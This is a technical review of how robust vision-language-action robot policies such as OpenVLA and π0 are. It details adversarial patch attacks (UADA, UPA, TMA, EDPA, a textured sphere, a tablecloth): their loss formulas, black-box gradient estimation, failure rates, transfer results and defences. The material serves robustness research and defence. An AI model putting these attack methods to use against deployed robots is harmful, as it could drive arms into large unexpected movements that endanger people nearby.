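# Robustness of embodied AI agents to adversarial and distribution-shift inputs

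## From image and instruction to robot action: terms and measures

An embodied agent perceives a physical or simulated world and acts in it through a body, such as a robot arm. Its policy is the function that chooses the next action from the agent's observations and instructions. In recent years, many research groups have stopped training policies from scratch. They start with a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots until it outputs motor commands. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs robot actions. Researchers call the underlying vision-language model the backbone.

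Robot data are scarce, so VLAs build on models trained on other data. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an openly available VLA of the same name, reports that even the largest robot manipulation datasets hold only 100,000 to a million examples, while the models it builds on were probably trained on trillions of tokens of text and images. These models have known weaknesses. Image models fail on pictures with small, calculated changes, and language models give different answers when someone rewords the question. Two questions depend on what happens between the camera and the motors: how much these weaknesses carry over to a robot, and whether a robot becomes more robust if something discrete and readable, such as a written plan or a short program, comes between perception and action.

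### How a VLA turns pixels into motion

OpenVLA is a good first case because its weights are public and, as *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes, many later systems build on it. At each step it receives the instruction and one camera picture, 224 pixels square. Two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each divide the picture into 256 patches and turn every patch into a vector. SigLIP's vectors carry more information about what objects are, while DINOv2's carry more about where they are. A small network, the projector, maps the combined vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, processes the image vectors together with the instruction and outputs seven tokens. Three specify how far the robot's hand should move, three specify how it should turn, and one controls the gripper.

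Llama 2 has no tokens for motion, so the designers reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary. For each of the seven numbers in an action, they divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins and gave each bin one of these tokens. Training is ordinary next-token prediction on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. The model produces about six actions a second on one consumer graphics card. It has no memory, and *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) points out that it chooses each action from the current image alone.

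Developers of vision-language models often freeze the image encoder during training, since this may preserve the robust features it learned from web data. OpenVLA found that robot control required retraining the encoder. Its training also went through the robot data 27 times, whereas a language model usually sees its data once or twice. The backbone in the finished robot policy therefore differs from the original trained on web data, and a weakness measured in the original may be larger or smaller in the policy.

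Many later models dropped the motion tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a follow-up to OpenVLA that replaces the layer that picks tokens with a small network that outputs continuous numbers. The model in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, pairs a 3-billion-parameter backbone with a smaller network of about 300 million parameters, called the action expert. The model takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and the action expert produces a chunk of 50 future actions at once.

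It does so by flow matching. During training, the procedure blends a recorded chunk of actions with random noise, and the expert learns in which direction to push the blend so that it comes closer to the recording. In use, the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps. If *A* is the current version of the chunk, *o* the observation and *v* the direction the network puts out, each step is

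$$A \leftarrow A + 0.1\, v(A, o).$$

After the tenth step, *A* holds usable motions. The robot carries out the first 16 or 25 of them, depending on the arm, before the model receives a new image, so it moves for half a second or more without visual feedback.

The successor keeps the action expert and adds a stage of text. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, first train on discrete action tokens, because that is faster, and then add flow matching for use on the robot. When someone asks for a clean kitchen, the model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then produces motions for it. In symbols, with *ℓ* for the instruction, *ℓ̂* for the subtask, *o* for the observation and *a* for the chunk of actions,

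$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell).$$

The first factor on the right does not contain *ℓ*, so the user's wording affects the arm's motion only through the subtask. An odd phrase does no harm if the model still writes the right subtask, but a wrong subtask misdirects every motion that follows.

*OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists some current VLAs with continuous action heads and others with discrete tokens. Most use backbones of 2 to 4 billion parameters, which are small compared with today's chatbots.

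### Two places to test them

Most experiments on VLAs measure the success rate, which is the share of rollouts that complete the task. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success or the step limit. The simulated tasks often come from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 130 tasks for studying how robots keep learning over time, with 50 human demonstrations for each. The simulator determines success by checking predicates, such as whether the bowl is on the plate.

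The suites differ in what varies from task to task. In LIBERO-Spatial the robot must always put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls that differ only in position. LIBERO-Object changes the object to pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and changes only what the robot should do, so a policy cannot infer the task from the picture and has to use the instruction. Each of these suites has ten tasks. Another hundred tasks mix all three kinds of variation, and Liu and colleagues split them into 90 short tasks (LIBERO-90) and ten long ones (LIBERO-Long).

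Researchers usually train a VLA on demonstrations of the tasks they test it on. For example, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attack four versions of OpenVLA, each trained on one LIBERO suite. An ordinary LIBERO score therefore measures performance under familiar conditions and is weak evidence of how the model would perform with a different camera angle or a differently worded instruction.

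SIMPLER, from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), takes policies trained on real robots and tests them in simulation, which is cheaper and easier to repeat. To make the results credible, Li, Hsu and colleagues put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto them, and tuned the simulated joints until the arm traced recorded motions. They then ran six versions of several policies on three tasks, both in simulation and on real robots. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.92.

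SIMPLER's simulated results also matched real-robot results when conditions changed. Li and colleagues altered background, lighting, distracting objects, table surface and camera position, and reported each effect as success in the altered scene minus success in the original one, averaged over variants. Camera position and table surface had large effects both in simulation and on the real robot, while lighting and distractors had much smaller ones. Patterned tabletops cut success by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, while plain new colours cut it by 4% and 2%. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's stock robot arm, but succeeded 29.3% of the time once the arm was recoloured to look real. As a check, the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again fell more than a rival policy's. SIMPLER can therefore predict some real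 weaknesses, but the Octo-Base result shows that a low score in simulation may come from the rendering.

### Worst case and average case

An adversarial example is an input that an optimiser has changed to make a model err. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that a change too faint for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) confined the change to one region of the image but put no limit on how visible it could be. Anyone can print such a patch and place it in front of a camera. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang et al., 2017) applied adversarial examples to neural networks that choose actions, and showed that small changes to the screen image made agents trained on Atari games play much worse.

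An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients and use them to compute which change to the input does the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't read these but can, for example, use a transfer attack, which optimises the change on one model and applies it to another.

A robot policy can fail on inputs that no attacker designed. One such input is a paraphrase, a reworded instruction that asks for the same task, which any user may produce. More generally, a distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Every new home is a distribution shift for a household robot, but broad enough training data can handle this kind of shift. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot data from up to 104 locations and tested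 them in mock homes outside the training data. The 104-location version did about as well as a control version that had trained on data from the test homes. Both did much worse without the other sources in the training mix, such as recordings of other robots.

Worst-case and average robustness need different formulas. Let *S*(*π*, *s*, *δ*) be the probability that policy *π* completes the task from starting situation *s* when a perturbation *δ* applies, for instance a particular patch. Let *Δ* be the set of perturbations we allow, and *D* the usual distribution of starting situations. Worst-case success is

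$$R_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,[\,S(\pi, s, \delta)\,].$$

Here one perturbation has to serve for all starting situations, like a single printed patch. If the attacker may pick a new one for each rollout, the minimum moves inside the average and the result can only go down. For average success under a shift there is no attacker, only a changed distribution *D′* of scenes and instructions:

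$$R_{\text{shift}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D'}\,[\,S(\pi, s)\,].$$

A good average score under *D′* does not imply a good worst-case score over *Δ*, or vice versa. A policy that handles 990 of 1,000 rewordings perfectly and fails on the other ten every time has an average of 99% and a worst case of zero. Conversely, a policy may withstand every change of a few brightness levels per pixel and still fail when someone moves the camera, because a moved camera lies outside *Δ*. The worst case guarantees a minimum for the average only if *Δ* contains everything that *D′* can produce.

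Sampling scenes from *D′* gives an estimate of average success, with a margin of error, while an attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case success. If a patch brings success down to 20%, the true minimum is 20% or lower. A failed attack may mean that the policy is robust or that the search for an attack was poor.

### Reworded prompts and language models

There is good evidence that language models are still sensitive to wording, but it depends on the kind of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, and measured how far scores fell under the worst variant of each kind of change. Typos, split words and similar surface damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 percentage points on average and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered their scores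 by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively.

The results for small models are more relevant to robots, since VLAs run on small backbones. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 lost 9.3 points from surface damage and 1.2 from paraphrases. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 9.4 points from surface damage and none from paraphrases. This suggests that clean rewording does little harm to a small language model's performance. However, Romanou and colleagues caution that another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by making them more standard.

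Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions and tested 34 language models on them. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Romanou and colleagues found rankings much less stable, with a single alteration reordering their six open models in 63% of cases. The wide spread of scores among the 34 models helps reconcile these findings. Their averages range from 24% to 87% correct, so small losses do little to change their order.

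Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt and how much from the difficulty of the question. The prompt accounts for roughly half of the variation for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because each model answered only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced the average loss only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38. They cite Cao and colleagues, who argue for reporting the result for the worst prompt instead of the average, which is the choice between the two formulas above.

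None of this establishes how a VLA handles reworded instructions. A policy trained on one LIBERO suite repeatedly gets the same ten tasks, with hardly more than ten distinct sentences describing them. This training does nothing to preserve whatever tolerance for rewording the policy's backbone had.

### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

A robot's mistakes change its later inputs, unlike a language model's wrong answers on a test with fixed questions. If the robot moves its hand the wrong way, the next image is taken from the wrong position, and the robot has to choose its next action from there.

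A single error may be harmless. Wang and colleagues point out that neighbouring bins in OpenVLA's output differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that moves the choice one bin over hardly moves the arm. The attacks that work drive the arm far off or keep it going in the wrong direction, and errors in one dimension tend to spread and grow as the motion continues. This is why the average error per action predicts success poorly. When Li and colleagues ranked the policies in the SIMPLER study by how closely their actions matched recorded ones, the correlation with real success was 0.31, compared with 0.92 for running the policies in simulation.

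A simple calculation shows how fast small risks add up. Suppose a task takes 50 decisions, and each of them independently ruins it with probability 0.02. The chance of success is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

If mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the task, a policy that makes the right decision 98% of the time fails almost two times in three on a task that takes 50 decisions. OpenVLA, at six actions a second, makes 50 decisions in a little over eight seconds. π0, on an arm that takes a new picture every half second, makes them in 25 seconds. Chunks are attractive partly because the robot makes fewer decisions in the same time and so has fewer chances to go wrong, but it cannot react to anything that happens during a chunk.

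The assumption of independence is false, and it can make the estimated success rate too low or too high. A patch on the table, a badly placed camera or an unfamiliar word in the instruction remains present throughout the rollout, so errors can cluster in particular rollouts. If a 2% error rate came entirely from 2% of rollouts in which every decision was wrong, success would be 98%. One mistake can also make another more likely. Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, and a mistake puts the robot in a position that good demonstrations rarely show.

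A policy can sometimes correct its errors during a task. If the hand is a centimetre off, the policy can adjust it after the next camera image, and a dropped cup is often still within reach. Whether the policy recovers depends on its training. Black and colleagues say that a model trained only on high-quality recordings does not learn to recover, because those recordings contain few mistakes, so they also train on lower-quality data. The success rate under an attack therefore depends on how badly the attack distorts each action and how much opportunity the policy has to recover, and only complete rollouts measure both.

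### Where something discrete can come in

The phrase "discrete layer between perception and action" could mean at least five things, and people who argue over the benefits of such a layer do not always mean the same one.

| Place | What is discrete | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action tokens | The numbers in a motor command | OpenVLA's 256 bins |
| Written reasoning | Sentences the model writes before it acts | π0.5's subtask, "pick up the plate" |
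| Symbolic plan | Steps, and predicates such as On(bowl, plate) | A problem file for a planning algorithm |
| Program | Calls to named skills, with loops and conditions | Python code that finds an object and grasps it |
| Learned codes | Entries in a codebook that comes out of training | An image or motion compressed to a few code numbers |

Plans and programs are built from primitives, which are named basic skills such as pick, place or close. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) surveys agents that use them. At one end of the range, a language model picks one primitive at a time from a fixed menu, as in SayCan, which also weighs how likely each skill is to succeed from the current state. At the other end, as in Code as Policies, the model writes a whole Python program that calls perception and control functions and can contain its own feedback loops. A person can read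 such a program and fix a faulty line. The survey contrasts this approach with end-to-end policies, which produce actions without a program in between. The distinction is not sharp, since π0.5 writes a readable subtask but its makers call it end-to-end because one network produces both the subtask and the actions.

Learned codes are discrete, but nobody has assigned them meanings, so a person who reads "code 417" learns nothing about the scene unless someone works out what the code stands for.

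Action tokens only divide a policy's output into discrete values. They look like words, but they are not a symbolic layer. A token that stands for "two centimetres to the left" is the same whether the robot is reaching for a cup or a knife. It names no object, relation between objects or goal, so it contains nothing that could be checked against the instruction before the arm moves. LIBERO has a symbolic description in the predicates that define success, but the simulator uses them for scoring and the policy does not receive them as input.

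The bins also offer little protection. An ordinary neural network maps the picture to a bin, so a white-box attacker can follow its gradients as in any image classifier. Wang and colleagues do this by taking a probability-weighted average over all 256 bins, which turns the discrete choice into a smooth quantity that an optimiser can adjust. A strong enough attack can move the choice beyond the neighbouring bin to the far end of the range.

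## A printed patch that makes OpenVLA fail

Wang and colleagues first posted their study in November 2024 and presented a revised version at the computer-vision conference ICCV in October 2025. In *AttackVLA*, a later comparison of attacks, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) credit them with first revealing that VLAs are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Wang and colleagues' attack is a colourful patch that covers 5% of the camera image, or roughly 50 by 50 of OpenVLA's 224 by 224 pixels. An optimiser adjusts the colours inside the patch but leaves the model, the instruction and the rest of the picture unchanged. Other groups now use these patches to test defences. *Detect and Suppress* (2026), for instance, uses one of Wang and colleagues' three attacks against π0.5 and another VLA, SmolVLA.

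### What the patch should achieve

An attack on an image classifier usually aims for any label except the right one. This goal is weak against OpenVLA, whose labels are bins of action values, because choosing the adjacent bin counts as an error but hardly changes the motion. On a range from -1 to 1, such an error turns a correct value of 0.2 into about 0.208.

Wang and colleagues keep this ordinary goal as a baseline, which they call the Untargeted Manipulation Attack (UMA). Let *x* be the input, *δ* the patch, *F* the probabilities that the model gives to the bins, and *y* the correct bins. The optimiser then minimises

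$$L_{\text{UMA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathrm{CE}(F(x+\delta),\, y)\,].$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct bin less probability. The formula ignores where the lost probability goes.

Their first robot-specific objective, the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA), does specify where it should go. For each attacked number it picks the end of the range that lies farther from the correct value, which for 0.2 is -1. It then pulls the model's output towards that end. With *ã* for the probability-weighted average over the bins and *a*^far for the far end, the quantity to minimise is

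$$L_{\text{UADA}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i (\tilde a_i - a_i^{\text{far}})^2\Big].$$

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) concerns only the three numbers that move the hand through space. Taken together they form an arrow, *p* for the correct movement and *p̂* for the attacked one:

$$L_{\text{UPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat p \cdot p}{\lVert \hat p\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert} + \beta\,\frac{1}{\lVert \hat p - p\rVert}\right].$$

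The first term is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and -1 when they point in opposite directions, so minimising it turns the hand away from its goal. The second term shrinks as the arrows move apart, and the constants *α* and *β* set the balance between the two terms.

In the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) the attacker chooses a value *t* in advance, for one number or several, and trains the patch to make the model output it:

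$$L_{\text{TMA}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathrm{CE}(F(x+\delta),\, t)\,].$$

In the main experiments *t* is zero, which for a position number means "do not move along this axis".

Success and failure alone would hide how far a patch pushes the arm, so Wang and colleagues also define the normalised action discrepancy (NAD). It is the deviation from the correct action as a share of the largest deviation the range allows, averaged over the *n* attacked numbers:

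$$\mathrm{NAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat a_i - a_i|}{\max\big(|a_i - a_i^{\min}|,\; |a_i - a_i^{\max}|\big)}.$$

In the same range from -1 to 1, a correct value of 0.2 and an attacked output of -0.4 give a deviation of 0.6. The largest possible deviation is 1.2, the distance from 0.2 to -1, so the discrepancy is 0.6 / 1.2 = 50%. An error of one bin gives a discrepancy of about 0.008 / 1.2, which is under 1%.

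### Failure rates in simulation

Wang and colleagues attacked the four OpenVLA variants, one for each LIBERO suite. For every patch, they ran each of a suite's ten tasks 50 times, for a total of 500 rollouts per suite. A rollout counts as a failure if the robot has not finished within the maximum number of steps in that suite's training data. They pasted the patch into the camera image at a fixed place for each suite, where it covered neither the robot nor any object.

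The patches come in two sets. The first was made with simulated data and the LIBERO-Long variant of OpenVLA, so only the LIBERO-Long tests attack the model used to make the patches. The second was made with the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robots in 24 environments. The paper labels the second set "Physical", but its failure rates come from the same LIBERO simulator.

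| Patch | Numbers attacked | NAD, simulated data | Failure rate, simulated data | NAD, real data | Failure rate, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.5% | – | 23.5% |
| Random noise | – | – | 28.3% | – | 28.3% |
| UMA (baseline) | First position | 14.1% | 99.8% | 26.7% | 73.8% |
| UMA (baseline) | All three positions | 11.4% | 99.5% | 23.8% | 78.8% |
| UADA | First position | 21.0% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 96.8% |
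| UADA | All three positions | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% | 100% |
| UPA | All three positions | 14.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 70.7% |
| TMA, target zero | All three positions | – | 100% | – | 86.6% |

The failure rates are averages over the four suites. The damage comes from the optimised pattern, because covering 5% of the image with a random patch raises the average failure rate by less than five percentage points. Most of that increase comes from LIBERO-Spatial, where failures rose from 15.3% to 28.8%. The patch's placement may explain this, because Wang and colleagues put it near the middle of the image in that suite and near the left edge in the others.

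The patch stays in view and alters the arm's movement again after each new image, so a discrepancy of 21% can leave the robot with almost no successes.

The TMA failure rates depended on which number was held at zero. Holding any single position number at zero produced failure rates above 99% with patches from simulated data. Holding the rotation about the x-axis at zero produced a rate of only 67.6%, and 37.4% on LIBERO-Object. Wang and colleagues explain that picking up something like a bowl does not require this rotation. They also tried targets other than zero for the first position number, with average failure rates between 74% and 88%. The model's output differed from the chosen value by 0.05 to 0.13 on average, so the attacker has fairly precise control over one number.

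Making the robot fail is still far from controlling what it does. Li, Zhao and colleagues observe that existing attacks either cause unspecific failures or make the robot stand still, and that there had been little work on steering a VLA through a long sequence of chosen actions. They do this by tampering with the training data, which requires far more access than placing a patch on a table.

The failure rate is also a poor measure of danger. An arm that doesn't move along one axis and an arm that swings across the table both count as failures. Wang and colleagues designed UADA to cause large unexpected movements, which are more likely to hurt someone, and in their plots of the hand's path UADA causes larger detours than the baseline. Under UPA the hand sometimes left the camera's field of view.

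### How much the robot-specific objectives add

The plain baseline, UMA, already reaches a failure rate of 99.8% in simulation. UMA lowers the probability of the correct bin, and nothing in its formula favours nearby bins. The concern that it would only shift the prediction to a neighbouring bin is mostly theoretical. With a correct value of 0.2, a discrepancy of 14.1% is 0.17, or about 22 bins. UPA, which Wang and colleagues designed for robots, causes fewer failures than the baseline on the same three numbers, with both sets of patches. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) likewise found only marginal differences on OpenVLA between UADA, UPA and its own newer attack.

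When almost every rollout fails, the failure rate is no longer useful for ranking the attacks, but the discrepancy still is. UADA pushes the actions about 1.5 times as far as the baseline does, with a discrepancy of 21.0% against 14.1% on one number and 17.9% against 11.4% on three. The metric compares the model's output with the correct action in the data, which even an unattacked model will not match exactly. Wang and colleagues give no discrepancy for the unattacked model or for the random patch, so it is unclear how much of the 14% or 21% is ordinary prediction error.

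UADA's advantage is clearer when patches have to transfer between models. None of the four victims is the model that the real-data patches were optimised on, yet UADA still causes failure rates of 96.8% and 100%, against 73.8% and 78.8% for the baseline. This threat is also more realistic, because an attacker can download the original OpenVLA, while the version a company has fine-tuned for its own robot may be private.

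That advantage appeared only in the revision. The November 2024 version used a different formula for UADA and ran 10 trials instead of the final version's 50, and in it the baseline mostly did better. Averaged over the four suites, the baseline's patches from real data caused failure rates of 71% on one number and 58% on three, compared with 53% and 57% for UADA. The new formula is the most likely reason for the reversal, but it may not be the only one, because the baseline's failure rate on three numbers also rose, from 58% to 79%.

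Other groups have confirmed the main result on OpenVLA. Li, Zhao and colleagues reran the attacks with the released code and measured average failure rates of 100% for UADA, 94% for UPA and 100% for TMA. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) optimised their patches on LIBERO-Spatial alone. OpenVLA's success rate on every suite was 1% or less under UADA, UMA and TMA, and between 1% and 10% under UPA. TMA was less consistent in *VLA-Hijack* (2026), where a patch made with the LIBERO-Spatial variant caused a failure rate of 99.4% on one OpenVLA variant but between 44% and 80% on the other three.

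The main experiments attack four versions of OpenVLA that share an architecture and most of their training, so a patch that works on all four has transferred only between similar models. The supplement also tests another VLA, LLaRA, on tasks from a different simulator. Its failure rate rose from 10.0% to at most 16.3% at the easiest of four difficulty levels, and from 11.9% to at most 27.2% at the next. The baseline's patches did about as well as UADA's. The test didn't include a random patch for comparison, so some of the increase could come from having any patch in the image. Li, Zhao and colleagues also report much weaker effects on VLAs with other architectures.

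### The patch on a real table

Wang and colleagues ran the real-robot test on a UR10e arm with a gripper and one fixed webcam. The tasks were to put a carrot on a plate, put corn on a plate, put a carrot into a bowl and turn a pot upright. They counted only tasks that the robot completed without the patch, so ordinary failures should not inflate the result. Over 100 trials, a patch made with UADA had an attack success rate of just over 43%.

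That is less than half the rate in simulation, which is unsurprising because a pasted patch always has the same size, angle and brightness. The optimisation used rotated and skewed copies of the patch, but the simulated tests used only the straight one. A printed patch's appearance also varies with the room's lighting, the printer's colours and the arm passing in front of it.

The 43% is a rough figure. If all 100 trials included the patch, chance alone could shift it by about ten points either way. The researchers also mention no trials with a random patch on the real arm. The same figure already appears in the November 2024 version, so the robot was probably never tested with patches from the revised UADA formula, which transfer much better in simulation.

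Wang, Xu and Li also tested OpenVLA on a different arm, a WidowX AI. The robot had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, and in 5 of 20 with a patch in view that was made using UPA, the objective that did worst in simulation. One task with 20 trials per condition cannot establish a general rate, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

Wang and colleagues also tried four defences that alter the image before it reaches the model: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, a median blur (which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings) and added random noise. They varied the strength of each and concluded that the attack gets past most of them. These defences suit faint changes spread over the whole image, which slight blurring or rounding can remove. A patch can use strong colours and shapes many pixels wide, and the widest blur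 they tried covers only 9 by 9 pixels. The result therefore rules out some simple fixes but does not show how well a defence designed for patches would work. Retraining the image encoder on attacked images, for example, does reduce the failures.

### Patches that resemble robot joints

Some of the finished patches closely resemble the joints of a robot arm, although none of the objectives involves a robot's appearance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data are responsible. A VLA often learns from one type of robot seen from a few camera positions, so it may come to rely on how that arm looks, which the optimiser then exploits. This is particularly plausible for OpenVLA, which receives no joint angles and so has to locate its gripper in the image. A false joint could mislead it about where the gripper is.

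A resemblance seen in a few pictures is weak evidence, but Wang, Xu and Li later tested the idea. They recorded which features OpenVLA's image encoder typically produces for the robot and which for the background, then checked how a UADA patch changes them. The patch produced strongly robot-like features at its own location and left most of the image's features nearly unchanged.

They then added a second robot arm to the scene, without any optimisation. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 78% to 6% on LIBERO-Spatial, from 73% to 7% on LIBERO-Object, from 68% to 2% on LIBERO-Goal and from 53% to 1% on LIBERO-Long. An ordinary-looking arm therefore lowers the success rate almost as much as an optimised patch does. Part of the drop may come just from having a large unfamiliar object in the scene. π0's success rate fell less, for example from 95% to 59% on LIBERO-Spatial. π0 receives joint angles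 and more than one camera image, and either may help it keep track of its real arm, though the two models differ in many other ways.

In another experiment, Wang, Xu and Li penalised UADA for changing the features of the real arm. As they increased the penalty, the attack weakened until it did about as little harm as a random patch. This fits the same explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the second arm because any extra constraint limits an optimiser's options.

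The explanation also suggests a defence. Wang and colleagues proposed using the arm's physical structure to work out where its joints must be, and rejecting images that contradict those positions. Wang, Xu and Li built a similar system that reads the joint sensors, calculates where the arm should appear in the image, and compares that with where the encoder's features place it. If the two positions differ, the system masks the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch. Under UADA patches, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from zero to between 45% and 75%, depending on the suite, within about ten points of its performance without a patch. With the defence, the real arm succeeded in 16 of 20 attacked trials. The method needs a calibrated camera, and Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that it would miss a patch that disguises an object without changing the robot's appearance.

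## Attacks on robot models the attacker has not seen

UADA needs the full weights of OpenVLA or a closely related model. An attacker without them can get hold of part of the model (such as its image encoder), run the policy many times and record its actions, or build the attack on a different model and hope it transfers. Only the last is an attack on a model the attacker has not seen, but attacks that papers call "black-box" or "universal" are often one of the first two kinds.

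### An attack on image features

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) in October 2025. EDPA targets the feature vectors that the image encoder passes to the language model, whereas UADA and UPA target particular numbers in OpenVLA's actions. Because EDPA doesn't use actions, the same procedure applies to policies with action tokens and to those that use flow matching.

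Let *p*ᵢ be the features of the *i*-th square of the clean image, *p′*ᵢ the features of the same square once the patch is in the picture, and *w*ⱼ the vector for the *j*-th token of the instruction. There are *N* squares and *M* tokens. One part of the objective measures how far the patch changes the match between picture and instruction:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\big|.$$

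Because of the absolute value, any change counts, whether a square comes to resemble the word "bowl" less or more. The other part measures how far the attacked features have moved from the clean ones:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i, p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i, p'_j)/\tau)}.$$

When a square's clean features match its own attacked features far better than those of any other square, the fraction is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero. The loss grows as that match weakens, and the constant *τ* sets how sharply the formula separates good matches from poor ones. After bringing the two parts to a common scale, the optimiser adjusts the patch to maximise their weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on the contrast term.

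EDPA can be applied to different models, but each patch is made with the target model's own encoder, projector and word vectors. The public version of SigLIP is not an exact substitute for an encoder retrained on robot data, and an attacker who has obtained the retrained encoder will often have the rest of the model too. EDPA therefore reduces how much of the model an attacker has to understand more than how much of it they have to obtain.

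The tests ran in LIBERO with OpenVLA, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, the follow-up to OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers. These are the failure rates, averaged over the four suites:

| Model | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | One | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Two | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | Two | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

The random patch harms OpenVLA much more here than in the UADA study, perhaps because the patches here sometimes cover an object. The fairer measure of the optimised pattern is the extra harm it does compared with the random patch, which is about 53 points for OpenVLA, 50 for OpenVLA-OFT and 27 for π0.

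For the two-camera models, the attack pasted a patch into each camera image separately, so the patches do not represent one physical object seen from two angles. These models still resisted the attack better than OpenVLA. The paper suggests that extra camera views help, and that π0 relies less on the robot arm's appearance because its robot training included wrist-camera images from the start, while OpenVLA-OFT's included them only in fine-tuning. Three models that differ in many other ways are too few to confirm either explanation.

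EDPA patches transfer to models they were not made for, but they are much less effective there than against the model they were made for. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made patches on OpenVLA-OFT and used them against two other policies. π0's success rate fell from 90% to 49%, and π0.5's from 94% to 68%. Random patches in the same places reduced the rates to 73% and 87%, so the optimised pattern accounted for about 23 points of the drop for π0 and 18 for π0.5.

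### What later attackers need to know

Several studies from 2026 put the adversarial pattern on something that could plausibly be in a robot's workspace, or reduce what the attacker has to know. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a textured sphere with a 3 cm radius. Liu and colleagues put theirs on a tablecloth. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, which makes patches that look like ordinary pictures. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind UADA), the attacker sees only the beginning of a rollout.

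| Attack | What the attacker uses | Policies attacked | Real-robot trials | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere (Yang and colleagues) | Many runs of the victims, no weights | π0, RDT | Five tasks per policy, number of trials unstated | None |
| Tablecloth (Liu and colleagues) | Weights of OpenVLA-OFT, nothing from the victims | π0, π0.5, X-VLA | None | Plain cloth and randomly patterned cloths |
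| DURA (Han and colleagues) | The victim's weights, or only its actions | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | One task, number of trials unstated | Ordinary patch, in simulation only |
| Partial view (Wang and colleagues) | The model's attention maps and gradients, and the first 10 to 40 frames | OpenVLA, Hume | Two tasks, each with 50 attacked and 50 normal trials | None |

Only the tablecloth attacks policies to which the attacker has had no access at all. The sphere's makers never read a weight, but they tuned it on the same two policies they then tested: π0 and RDT, a policy for two-armed robots. Their optimiser takes the current texture *P* and a random pattern *Δ* of plus and minus ones. It adds a little of the pattern, runs the robot, subtracts the same amount, runs the robot again, and compares the losses:

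$$g = \frac{L(P + c\Delta) - L(P - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta.$$

Here *c* is the size of the change and *g* is an estimate of the gradient. The search ran 500 such rounds for each pair of policy and task and took about a week on a data-centre graphics card.

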